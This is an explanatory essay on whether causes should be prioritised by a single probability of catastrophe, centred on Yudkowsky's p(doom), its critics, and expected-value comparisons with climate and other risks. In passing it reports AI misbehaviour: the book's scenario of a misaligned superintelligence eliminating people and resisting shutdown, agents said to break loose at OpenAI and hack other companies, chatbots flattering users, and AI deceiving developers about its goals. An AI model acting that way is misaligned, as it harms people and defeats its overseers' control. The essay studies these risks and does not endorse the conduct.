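# Prioritising causes on a single probability estimate: AI risk, Yudkowsky's p(doom) and the comparison with climate change

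## What is being compared, and what does the objection say?

People who want to do good on a large scale have to choose among problems, because money or a career spent on one can't be spent on another. Some choose by comparing estimated probabilities of catastrophe. For example, a fundraiser might urge donors to put the risks of artificial intelligence ahead of everything else because a well-known researcher thinks AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone. If the pitch offers no support for that number beyond the researcher's belief, critics call the case fragile. They add that a case for prioritising climate change, or any other cause, is just as fragile if it rests on one model's output.

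Much of the vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A *cause area* is a broad problem that donors or workers can choose, such as AI risk, climate change, pandemics or global health. *Cause prioritisation* means comparing cause areas to decide where extra money or work would do the most good. For example, in *Where I am donating in 2024*, a donor ranks AI above the other threats to humanity's survival and gives a confidence level for each step: 90% that climate change is not a serious existential threat, and 95% that engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction.

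In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda proposed building the movement's whole introductory pitch around two such numbers. He thought most of the movement's key conclusions follow if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and biological threats at least a 0.1% chance. He argues for the 1% at some length, which makes his pitch better than the fundraiser's, but the whole argument still depends on the number.

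A 1% estimate of this sort is a *subjective probability*, meaning that it expresses how strongly someone expects an event rather than a measured frequency. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) contrast it with estimates based on past cases. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can use physics and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a large one. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no agreed theory, so forecasters rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". That is harsher than the definition requires, because a subjective probability may sum up a good deal of evidence and thought. It may also sum up none, and readers cannot tell which from the figure alone.

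A *point estimate* is a single number given for an uncertain quantity, without a range. Nanda's best guess for the chance of extinction from AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty. Anyone who repeats that as "15%" turns it into a point estimate and drops the uncertainty. People do the same with surveys. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, either of which a fundraiser could quote as what the experts think.

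### What p(doom) leaves open

The best-known number of this kind is *p(doom)*, a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom); each estimate reflects a person's views on how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens by contrasting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has said 99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. Grey and Segerie list Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at above 95%.

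Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but part of it arises because people are answering different questions, which is Isaac King's main complaint in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024). The questions differ in how doom is defined, the date by which it would happen, and what the probability is conditional on.

People use p(doom) for different outcomes. The definition above includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, yet in one of the *Quick polls on AGI doom*, on a forum for effective altruists, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but these are people who use the word. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* gives an extreme example, in which AIs take nearly all of the reachable universe and leave humanity the Solar System. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but it falls within the philosopher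 Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Someone can therefore hold a p(doom) of 20% and put existential catastrophe at 90–98% without contradiction. Even careful writers confuse these outcomes. Grey and Segerie give the 2023 survey's mean as a 14.4% "extinction risk" within 100 years, although that question also covered disempowerment.

Time limits vary as much. King's list of possible meanings runs from AI killing everyone within 5–10 years to it doing so within 80–200 years, and he adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the future. The limit doesn't always matter much. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a mean of 14.4% with the hundred-year limit and 16.2% on the question without one. But estimates for ten years and two hundred years could differ widely.

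Then there is the condition. Some people give the probability of catastrophe outright, and others give it on the assumption that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving this century, that catastrophe is 50% likely if it does, and that AI is harmless otherwise. Then

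P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

and the forecaster can honestly answer "50%" or "15%" without changing a single belief. Conditions can also concern what people do about the danger. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to make the point: the risk of extinction is lower if the estimate already counts our attempts to deflect the asteroid, and a low figure reached that way is no reason to skip the deflecting.

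Another commenter, replying to King, invented a conversation between two people who mean different things by "doom". Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. Bob says his is 5%, and that building AI is worth the risk. Alice means disempowerment and isn't especially worried about extinction. Bob means extinction; he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it in exchange for having AI. They expect much the same future but disagree about whether it would be acceptable, which neither of them has mentioned. Matching numbers can also mislead. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter pictured two people at a party who each report an average of "seven" and go away thinking they agree, though they may have averaged completely different figures.

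Someone ranking causes by probability may be comparing answers to different questions. An AI estimate might give the probability of human disempowerment at any date, assuming AGI is built, while a climate estimate gives the unconditional probability of extinction by 2100. Ranking the causes by these two numbers would depend as much on how the questions were worded as on how large the dangers are.

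### The argument in steps

The comparison between AI and other causes has no standard published source. It circulates in online discussion, and any careful version of it is a reconstruction. One such version runs:

1. A case for prioritising a cause that depends on one unverified estimate is only as strong as that estimate.
2. The case for prioritising AI risk, when it depends on one person's p(doom), is therefore weak.
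3. The case for cause C, when it depends on one model's output, has the same structure.
4. So the case for C is weak too.

The opening premise has good published support. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80% probability of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for the evidence, because "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes a related complaint about arguments for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. He thinks bold claims about that future need extended argument "rather than manufactured probabilities". One of his targets is the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, meaning when each possible outcome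 is weighted by its probability. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's essay that he was using illustrative numbers to explain expected value, not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the real probability is negligible. The reply seems fair, but it doesn't undermine the premise, because the multiplication is sound but adds no support for the 1% figure.

Depending on a single estimate makes a case weak only if the estimate is poor. The critic therefore also has to hold that an unverified number is poor evidence, and "unverified" covers very different things, from a hunch that nobody can check to a model whose parts have passed many tests even though its final output has not. Two conclusions can each depend on a single estimate and still differ a lot in how well that estimate is supported. The argument carries over from AI to C only if C's number is about as badly supported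 as p(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of these probabilities in public policy. They argue that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A donor spending her own money is a private decision maker, so a critic who quotes the essay against her is misapplying it. An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus disputed even the narrower claim in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defending probabilities in policy discussion as a complement to scenarios and other qualitative predictions.

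This kind of reasoning is a *parity argument*. Two cases share a feature, so a verdict based on that feature must apply to both. The argument leaves open what that verdict should be. A critic who already distrusts p(doom) can use it to lower confidence in C. A supporter of C can use it to demand equal treatment, since donors who accept the AI case on one person's number should not reject C for relying on one model. People who worry about AI make the same demand for their own cause. King complains of opponents who accept everyday statements of probability but dismiss p(doom) as made up.

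The usual way to answer a parity argument is to find a relevant difference between the cases. In his essay, for example, Thorstad suggests that if a claim about the far future can be given a 1% probability without evidence, then so can a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols without end. Yetter-Chappell replied that this is not remotely as credible as the hypothesis he was defending, which is that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now and will later fall. That is the right kind of reply, whether or not he is correct about the difference in credibility.

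One possible difference between AI and climate change comes from King, who says that people persuaded the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without leading with specific probabilities, which they mostly kept to academic settings. If so, the climate case as most people have heard it doesn't have the structure in premise 3, and the objection applies only to versions that rely on one model.

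### Three complaints, and a conclusion that doesn't follow

Someone who says "it all rests on one number" may mean that the number is wrong, that it has only one source, or that the conclusion depends on it entirely. People confuse these objections, and each needs a different reply.

In the simplest case, the probability estimate is wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, wants to sound humble and says 5%. The scientific estimate is closer to 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is too high by a factor of about 700. More evidence about volcanoes would correct his estimate, but asking a thousand people who reason as he does would not.

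A number with one source may be correct, but nobody has checked it independently, and that can be hard to see from outside. titotal describes a prominent thinker who writes "5%" in a report on a new danger. A few colleagues read the report and settle near 5%, other people notice how many clever colleagues say 5%, and before long it is the moderate position. If the first thinker had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. Counting the people who say 5% would suggest a consensus, although there was only one independent estimate.

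A sensitivity test can show whether a conclusion depends on a probability estimate, by changing the estimate and checking whether the conclusion changes too. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* applies a rough version of this test to AI. It argues that nuclear war, pandemics and other rival risks each seem to carry less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, so AI ranks first among such risks whether its own probability is 2% or 90%. On that view, the ranking would stay the same even if Yudkowsky were far too pessimistic. It would still depend on the 1% threshold and the low figures for the rivals, which are also estimates. A commenter who works on prioritisation disagreed entirely, saying that forecasts like these are critical to setting budgets across cause areas and can determine whether an intervention helps or harms. Both may be right, since a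 change in the estimate can leave two causes in the same order but greatly change how money should be split between them.

None of the three complaints shows that a cause is unimportant. A donor who rejects the 95% pitch and then assumes the probability is low has adopted another unsupported estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development. One reader asked them how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can trust the high forecasts, and whether the chosen policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high.

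A low probability estimate can depend on a single kind of model as easily as a high one can. In *The most important climate change uncertainty*, the judgement that climate change is unlikely to bring about collapse relies on economic models that find only small effects. Those models may deserve that trust, but a donor who drops a cause because of such an estimate takes the same risk as one who picks a cause because of a p(doom).

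## What is Yudkowsky's estimate, and what supports it?

Grey and Segerie list Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate as "above 95%", which is only a lower bound. According to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of Kevin Roose's 2025 New York Times profile, Yudkowsky told Roose when they first met that there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. An online commenter used 99.99%, but had only heard that figure second-hand. Yudkowsky recalls being at around 50% in the early 2010s. None of these figures came with a calculation.

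Much of Yudkowsky's reputation for near-certainty comes from "Death with Dignity", an essay he published on April Fools' Day in 2022, in which, according to Lawfare, he called survival "unattainable". Many readers took the essay to mean that the probability of doom was close to 100%, but he later said that it was about fighting for changes in log-odds and wasn't meant to give an absolute number. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which here are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to about 67%, so the two improvements are equal in log-odds. This makes it possible to measure progress without stating humanity's current chance of survival. Even so, calling survival "unattainable" suggests that he thinks that chance is very low.

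Yudkowsky now refuses to give figures. "Stop making up these numbers," he told Roose, adding that if the probability is quite large and nobody knows when it will happen, people should just deal with it.

### Why he objects to p(doom)

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky gives his reasons for not using p(doom). He had spent two decades telling people to stop trading guesses about when AGI would arrive, and just as they seemed to be listening, they began trading p(doom) estimates instead. He thinks the number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

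His other objections are about what the number can express. He makes the familiar points that the chance of doom depends on what people do about it, and that people who give the same figure can hold very different views. He adds that his own sense of the odds is rough, and he suspects that forcing it into a number would distort his thinking. Most people also lack training in calibration, the skill of assigning probabilities so that, for example, events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

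Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) gives an example of how an accurate number may be of little use to the people who rely on it. Planners at a large mainframe computer company carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company needed to know whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, and the planners hadn't thought seriously about that.

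Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Two people who both say 30% might disagree about policy, with one thinking that safety tests before release would be enough and the other wanting a worldwide ban. His own answer to the policy question is far more informative about his view than the 99.5% figure. In his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he wrote "Shut it all down", and he wanted countries to be willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large AI training runs.

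Commenters on the thread found problems with his question too. One asked whether he meant a treaty, an American regulation, or something the leading AI companies would all adopt. Another pointed out that no policy is certain to prevent extinction, so Yudkowsky needed to say whether he wanted the remaining risk to be 10%, 1% or zero. Someone suggested reading the question as asking for a policy that makes AI no more dangerous than nuclear war already is, but that still requires estimating probabilities. The best defence came from a commenter who compared it to asking how to fix a door, where the person asking wants to hear about the broken hinge more than the probability that a new one will work.

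Yudkowsky, like his critics on this point, dislikes people ranking causes by his p(doom). He did say 99.5%, and he remains extremely confident, but he doesn't offer the figure as a reason for anyone else to believe him.

### The argument behind the near-certainty

Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which the two co-wrote with others, gives a shorter version of much the same case. Both are about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The argument runs roughly as follows.

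1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Once AI is better than people at AI research, it can also speed up its own improvement.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. AI companies are trying to build systems that can carry out long and difficult projects, and doing that well means steering towards an outcome and getting round whatever is in the way.
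3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers intended. Developers train modern AI and cannot write its motives in by hand. An AI that learned to paint a barn red might care about moving its arm smoothly, or about approving looks, and these would produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to have children and ended up with a species that invented contraception.
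4. An AI with the wrong goals would have reason to get rid of people. They use resources that it could put to other purposes, and they might try to switch it off. It needn't hate anyone. On this view, a world full of flourishing people is as unlikely to be the best way of meeting an alien mind's purposes as a prime number of stones is to be the best way of building a house.
5. Humanity would lose, and would get no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one.

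Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die *if* someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They conclude that nobody should build it, and they wrote the book in the hope that governments will stop anyone from doing so. The overall chance of doom therefore also depends on whether governments act to stop it.

That explains how Soares can give a figure that sounds much milder. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but only 60% sure that it will arrive within a decade, would put the chance of dying from it in that time at about 59%.

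They are nearly certain of the conclusion, while most people who found these steps plausible would call it "quite likely". Yudkowsky is so confident because he thinks it follows from what a superintelligence is, whatever the details of its design. When Roose asked whether recent progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models had changed his mind, Yudkowsky said this was like asking a physicist whether any recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs.

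Yudkowsky became confident by thinking through the ways the argument might fail and rejecting them, not by giving each step a probability and multiplying. In the discussion of his thread, a commenter aptly described such probabilities as "a summary statistic about my thoughts, not the output of a computation".

Lowering the estimate from 99.5% to 90% therefore wouldn't change any step of the argument, whereas a good objection to one step could lower it a lot. Because the number is only loosely tied to the argument, a reader who accepts that all five steps are plausible can't tell from the book whether they imply a probability of 60% or 99%. People also disagree about whether multiplying the steps' probabilities is a fair way to find out.

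### What critics of the book reject

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier writes that she seriously worries about superintelligent AI. She thinks some version of the danger is real but rejects the claim that humanity gets only one try. In her view, that claim depends on a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it so quickly that developers can learn nothing useful from the systems in between. If AI improves more gradually, they can make their mistakes with weaker systems and detect misbehaviour before any system is strong enough to take over.

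Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and Einstein's. Collier notes that AI has spent years in that range, improving quickly but fairly predictably.

Yudkowsky replied, Collier reports, that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, but his position has some merit. However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first capable of overpowering humanity, and nobody can safely do a trial run with it. But his argument for near-certain doom also requires that lessons from weaker systems be nearly useless when that system arrives. Collier thinks AI will stay similar enough for the lessons to help, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it will change too much. This seems to be their main disagreement, and evidence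 about real AI systems is relevant to it.

Some of that evidence arrived in 2026. The anniversary essay *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username) describes how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. That supports the claim that developers can't reliably control what their training produces. But these were failures of AI too weak to take over, and people survived to investigate them, as one would expect if Collier's gradual picture is right. How reassuring that is depends on how companies respond to the warnings. According to the essay, OpenAI was not even partly open about the events until the end of July, and the public learned in August that they were worse than the company had first implied.

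Collier also doubts that AI's values would be so alien. Current systems learn from human writing, and when they misbehave, the reasons are often familiar. For example, a chatbot may flatter its users into dependence because flattery keeps them engaged. She expects the authors to reply that the methods that keep today's chatbots polite may fail on more capable systems, and she concedes this. But it bothers her that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he expected programmers to write it by hand. He now supports the same conclusion on the grounds that developers grow AI through training. The newer argument might still be right, but his conclusion probably didn't depend much on the evidence, since it stayed the same when the evidence changed so much.

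These disagreements affect what donors should fund, even if they agree that AI is the most important cause. If doom is nearly certain without a worldwide halt, research on making current models safer is close to worthless and the money should go to campaigning for the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% could reasonably consider safety research one of the best things to fund and that limit a serious mistake.

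### Should a donor take his word for it?

Few donors have time to settle these arguments themselves, so many will want to know how far to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. He did more than almost anyone to start the field and has probably thought about the problem for longer than anyone else. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, grants this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments. But he thinks Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk deserves no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has spent a lot of time on the subject.

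Garfinkel's main evidence is a series of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010", and thought it would cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this was much of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team's AI would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers building "a brain in a box in a basement" with a handful of deep insights and very little computing power. The AI systems companies have built since then have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

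Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Defenders replied that anyone could assemble such a list about any prominent thinker. They compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. The forecast about his own team was also presented as "only a guess". Some of Garfinkel's other examples concern positions that Yudkowsky and many researchers still hold, so they count as errors only for someone who already thinks he is wrong.

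A fairer list would include his successes. Longterm Wiki credits him with a 2021 forecast that AI had a more than 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. AI did so. This counts modestly in his favour against people who gave a lower figure, but someone who gives an event a little over a 16% chance still thinks it probably won't happen.

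Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it properly, because he had done little in the post to weigh the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's expertise. He also wished he had explained how he chose the examples, and he was ready to drop one of them, about whether certain theorems on rational choice help much in predicting how advanced AI will behave. He kept the nanotechnology example, arguing that many people write bad school essays but very few decide at 20 that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years working to prevent it. The episode also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. Garfinkel seems right to keep the example, which gives some reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, though it can't show that he is wrong this time.

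The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments. In a new field, he argued, the people with no failed predictions are mostly people who never predicted anything important, so judging by track record rewards caution over insight. He would take Yudkowsky's general view of the problem seriously and correct for the overconfidence. For example, suppose that Yudkowsky gives 90% to some key claim and other researchers give it 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight:

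0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The result is about 20%, which is twice what the donor would have believed without Yudkowsky and nowhere near 90%.

Ngo thinks that experts are mainly useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that their exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel answered that it still matters whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. Another commenter showed how much the probability could matter when choosing between causes. Preventing a pandemic that would have wiped out humanity achieves little if AI wipes it out anyway, so the value of that work has to be multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't. The work keeps half its value if p(doom) is 50%, but only one ten-thousandth if p(doom) is 99.99%, which is 5,000 times less.

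Ngo replied that a donor who adopts Yudkowsky's probability should also adopt his opinion of how much money can do about AI, which Ngo takes to be very little. That is a good answer, and it also applies to the fundraiser's pitch, because a donor who adopts only the 95% leaves out other parts of Yudkowsky's view that might change what she does with her money.

### Counting the people who agree with him

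Deferring to one expert is most reasonable when the expert gets regular feedback. A patient can trust a surgeon who has performed an operation hundreds of times because someone has tracked how the patients did. Nobody can check Yudkowsky's estimate this way. A donor who knows little about AI should still adjust her view somewhat towards his, since he has studied the question and she hasn't. How much she should adjust depends on his forecasts about related matters and on whether other people who examined his reasons came to agree.

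The number of people who agree with a claim can be a poor guide to how much evidence their agreement provides. Suppose a donor thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then asserts it, and she thinks the expert is three times as likely to do so if it's true as if it's false. That triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If ten of the expert's admirers then repeat the claim, and would have done so whether or not it was true, she should stay at 25%. But if ten more experts had each reached the same view independently, each would triple the odds again. Together they would multiply the odds by 59,049 and leave her almost certain.

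Most people who agree with Yudkowsky fall between these extremes, because they have read his arguments and might have noticed a mistake. Suppose each of the ten admirers has a 90% chance of repeating the claim if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Each admirer's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. If they check independently, the ten together multiply the odds by about 3.2. Their combined agreement is therefore about as much evidence as one more expert's, and it leaves the donor about 52% confident in the claim.

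Garfinkel worries about "deference cascades", which work like the spread of the 5% in titotal's example. He noticed that "Death with Dignity" caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, and concluded that many people were reacting simply to the fact that Yudkowsky believed it. He also suspects that people who study AI risk lean towards high estimates, partly because those who find the danger convincing are more likely to take up the subject. A donor who hears similar figures from several people can ask each of them how they arrived at it, and count those who simply trust the same expert as little more than one source. The same applies to people who take Yann LeCun's near-zero estimate on trust.

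## How does a probability of catastrophe become a reason to prioritise a cause?

A donor who has settled on a p(doom), by deferring to someone or by working through the arguments herself, still has to work out what her money would change. The usual method is to calculate *expected value*, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If extra work makes a catastrophe less likely and has no other effects, the calculation comes down to

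value of the extra work = stakes × fall in probability

where the stakes are everything the catastrophe would destroy. Suppose a flood would kill 10,000 people and a sea wall would lower the chance of it from 3% to 1%. The wall saves 200 lives in expectation. It would also save 200 if it lowered the chance from 93% to 91%.

The level of risk, whether 3% or 93%, doesn't appear in the formula, but it limits how much risk anyone can remove. Work on a 0.1% risk can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, while work on a 10% risk could lower it by up to 10 points. The size of the risk doesn't show whether anyone can achieve that reduction.

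### From the level of risk to the fall

Effective altruists usually estimate the fall by way of two further ideas. *Tractability* is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would solve. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem already receives, and it matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities. For a risk, the pieces fit together like this:

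fall in probability = level of risk × share of the risk removed by 1% more effort × percentage increase in effort

Suppose cause A has a 10% chance of producing an existential catastrophe this century and cause B has a 0.1% chance. A donor has $10 million. Other people already spend $1 billion a year on A and $10 million a year on B, so her money would raise spending on A by 1% and on B by 100%. Assume that each extra 1% of spending removes 0.01% of either risk, and that these effects simply add up. Then her money lowers the two probabilities by

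A: 10% × 0.01% × 1 = 0.001 percentage points

B: 0.1% × 0.01% × 100 = 0.001 percentage points

A is a hundred times as dangerous and B is a hundred times as neglected, so they rank equally. If B's risk is also twice as easy to reduce, B ranks ahead by two to one. If instead the second $10 million spent on B does only half as much good as assumed, A ranks ahead by the same margin. A fundraiser who quotes only the 10% leaves out two other numbers the donor needs: how neglected the risk is and how easy it is to reduce.

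The share of the risk that spending would remove is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and some published calculations more or less assume it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's well-known estimate of the value of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would remove 1% of the risk and that 10<sup>16</sup> years of human life were at stake, enough for ten billion people to live on Earth for a million years. With the risk at 2% per century, the highest figure they considered, each year of life saved would cost 12.5 cents. If the money removed only 0.01% of the risk, each year would cost $12.50. Better forecasts of biological catastrophe would not help settle which figure is right.

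Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a benevolent planner who decides on behalf of humanity, and find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a low probability of catastrophe. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. The planner's willingness to pay is the highest price worth paying for a given reduction in risk. To justify funding a particular research programme, a donor also needs some reason to think that it would achieve that reduction for less.

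### Ord's table

The best-known ranking of this kind is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He puts AI at about 1 in 10, climate change and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. His estimate for all risks combined is 1 in 6.

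Ord warned readers not to treat the estimates as precise or completely objective. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), the blogger MichaelA found even this surprisingly confident, and joked that the numbers might be off by a factor of 10 to 50. A commenter noticed that many of the figures look as if Ord had rounded them to the nearest power of ten, which alone allows an error of up to a factor of √10 (about 3.2).

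The size of the margin affects the ranking. If AI is three times less likely to cause a catastrophe than Ord thinks and climate change is three times more likely, AI is still about 11 times as likely to cause one. If each estimate is out by a factor of ten in those directions, both risks are 1 in 100. The estimates can also become outdated. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had been falling while the risk of nuclear war had risen, so his view no longer quite matches the table, which gives those two risks the same probability.

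MichaelA then asked whether people should change their careers and donations because of the table. The size of a risk doesn't determine how much a donor can reduce it. Ord gives unforeseen dangers of human origin a probability of about 1 in 30, some 33 times his estimate for climate change, but a donor can't fund research into a danger she has never heard of. MichaelA suggested broad work such as improving how institutions make decisions, and noted that Ord's estimates are mainly about the scale of each problem, so their implications for donors "may not be immediately obvious".

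Work to reduce a real danger can even increase it. Ord counts asteroids among the existential risks, but Thorstad reports in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that Ord thinks research on deflecting them would be a bad idea. Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the technology too, and they'd be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

Ranking dangers by probability also assumes that the stakes are equal. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the concept, treats that assumption as usually reasonable when comparing existential risks. It is much less reasonable when one of the options is global health, or when work on a risk also does other good. Cutting carbon emissions prevents some deaths from heat whether or not climate change could end civilisation, and Ord's table does not include those deaths.

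### A fund that offered to pay for a different number

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for published analysis that changed its estimates about AI. One estimate was a 15% chance that, if someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed. The fund offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its view of when AGI would arrive. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund and announced the contest, said that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

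The 15% was Beckstead's subjective probability, and the announcement called such figures "what we would consider fair betting odds". He largely agreed with an analysis by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the argument for AI catastrophe into premises and puts a probability on each. He said he would probably change his mind if someone showed that those probabilities should be much higher or lower. A donor could examine this support for the 15%, but had no such reasoning to examine for the fundraiser's 95%.

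She would also have to notice that the 15% is conditional on AGI being developed by 2070. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, so his probability for 2070 must lie between the two. Multiplying that range by 15% gives an unconditional risk of 3% to 9% from AGI developed by 2070.

The fund paid only for large changes to an estimate because these would have clearer consequences for its work. A commenter supported this policy with a mathematical argument that moving an estimate a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as moving it all the way, because a small change affects few decisions and improves each only slightly.

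Another commenter objected that the big prizes left out much of what should determine the fund's spending. A convincing argument that AI is very dangerous but that money can do little about it would not have changed any of the listed probabilities. It might have won one of the smaller prizes, of at least $50,000, for work that informed the fund's overall view. It is sensible to ask about the level of risk separately, since it is one factor in the calculation, but the fund could have spent its money badly even if its 15% estimate was correct.

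FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead, who had left the fund by then, thought it very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy, another large funder, ran its own contest the next year. Its stated goal was again to find considerations that could change the funder's view of when transformative AI would arrive and how much catastrophic risk it would bring, and it drew 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One winning essay argued that a particular route to catastrophe, in which an AI deceives its developers about its goals, is less than 1% likely by default.

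### Why a higher p(doom) can weaken the case

Suppose two researchers agree that some discovery would be a huge advance in AI safety. It would lower the first researcher's p(doom) from 20% to 10% and the second's from 99% to 98%. Both think it would roughly double the odds of survival, from 4:1 to 9:1 for the first (a factor of 2.25) and from 1:99 to 2:98 for the second (a factor of about 2). But the probability of catastrophe falls by ten percentage points on the first researcher's estimates and by one on the second's. If a donor values work by how many percentage points it removes, the first researcher's estimates give her ten times as much reason to fund it.

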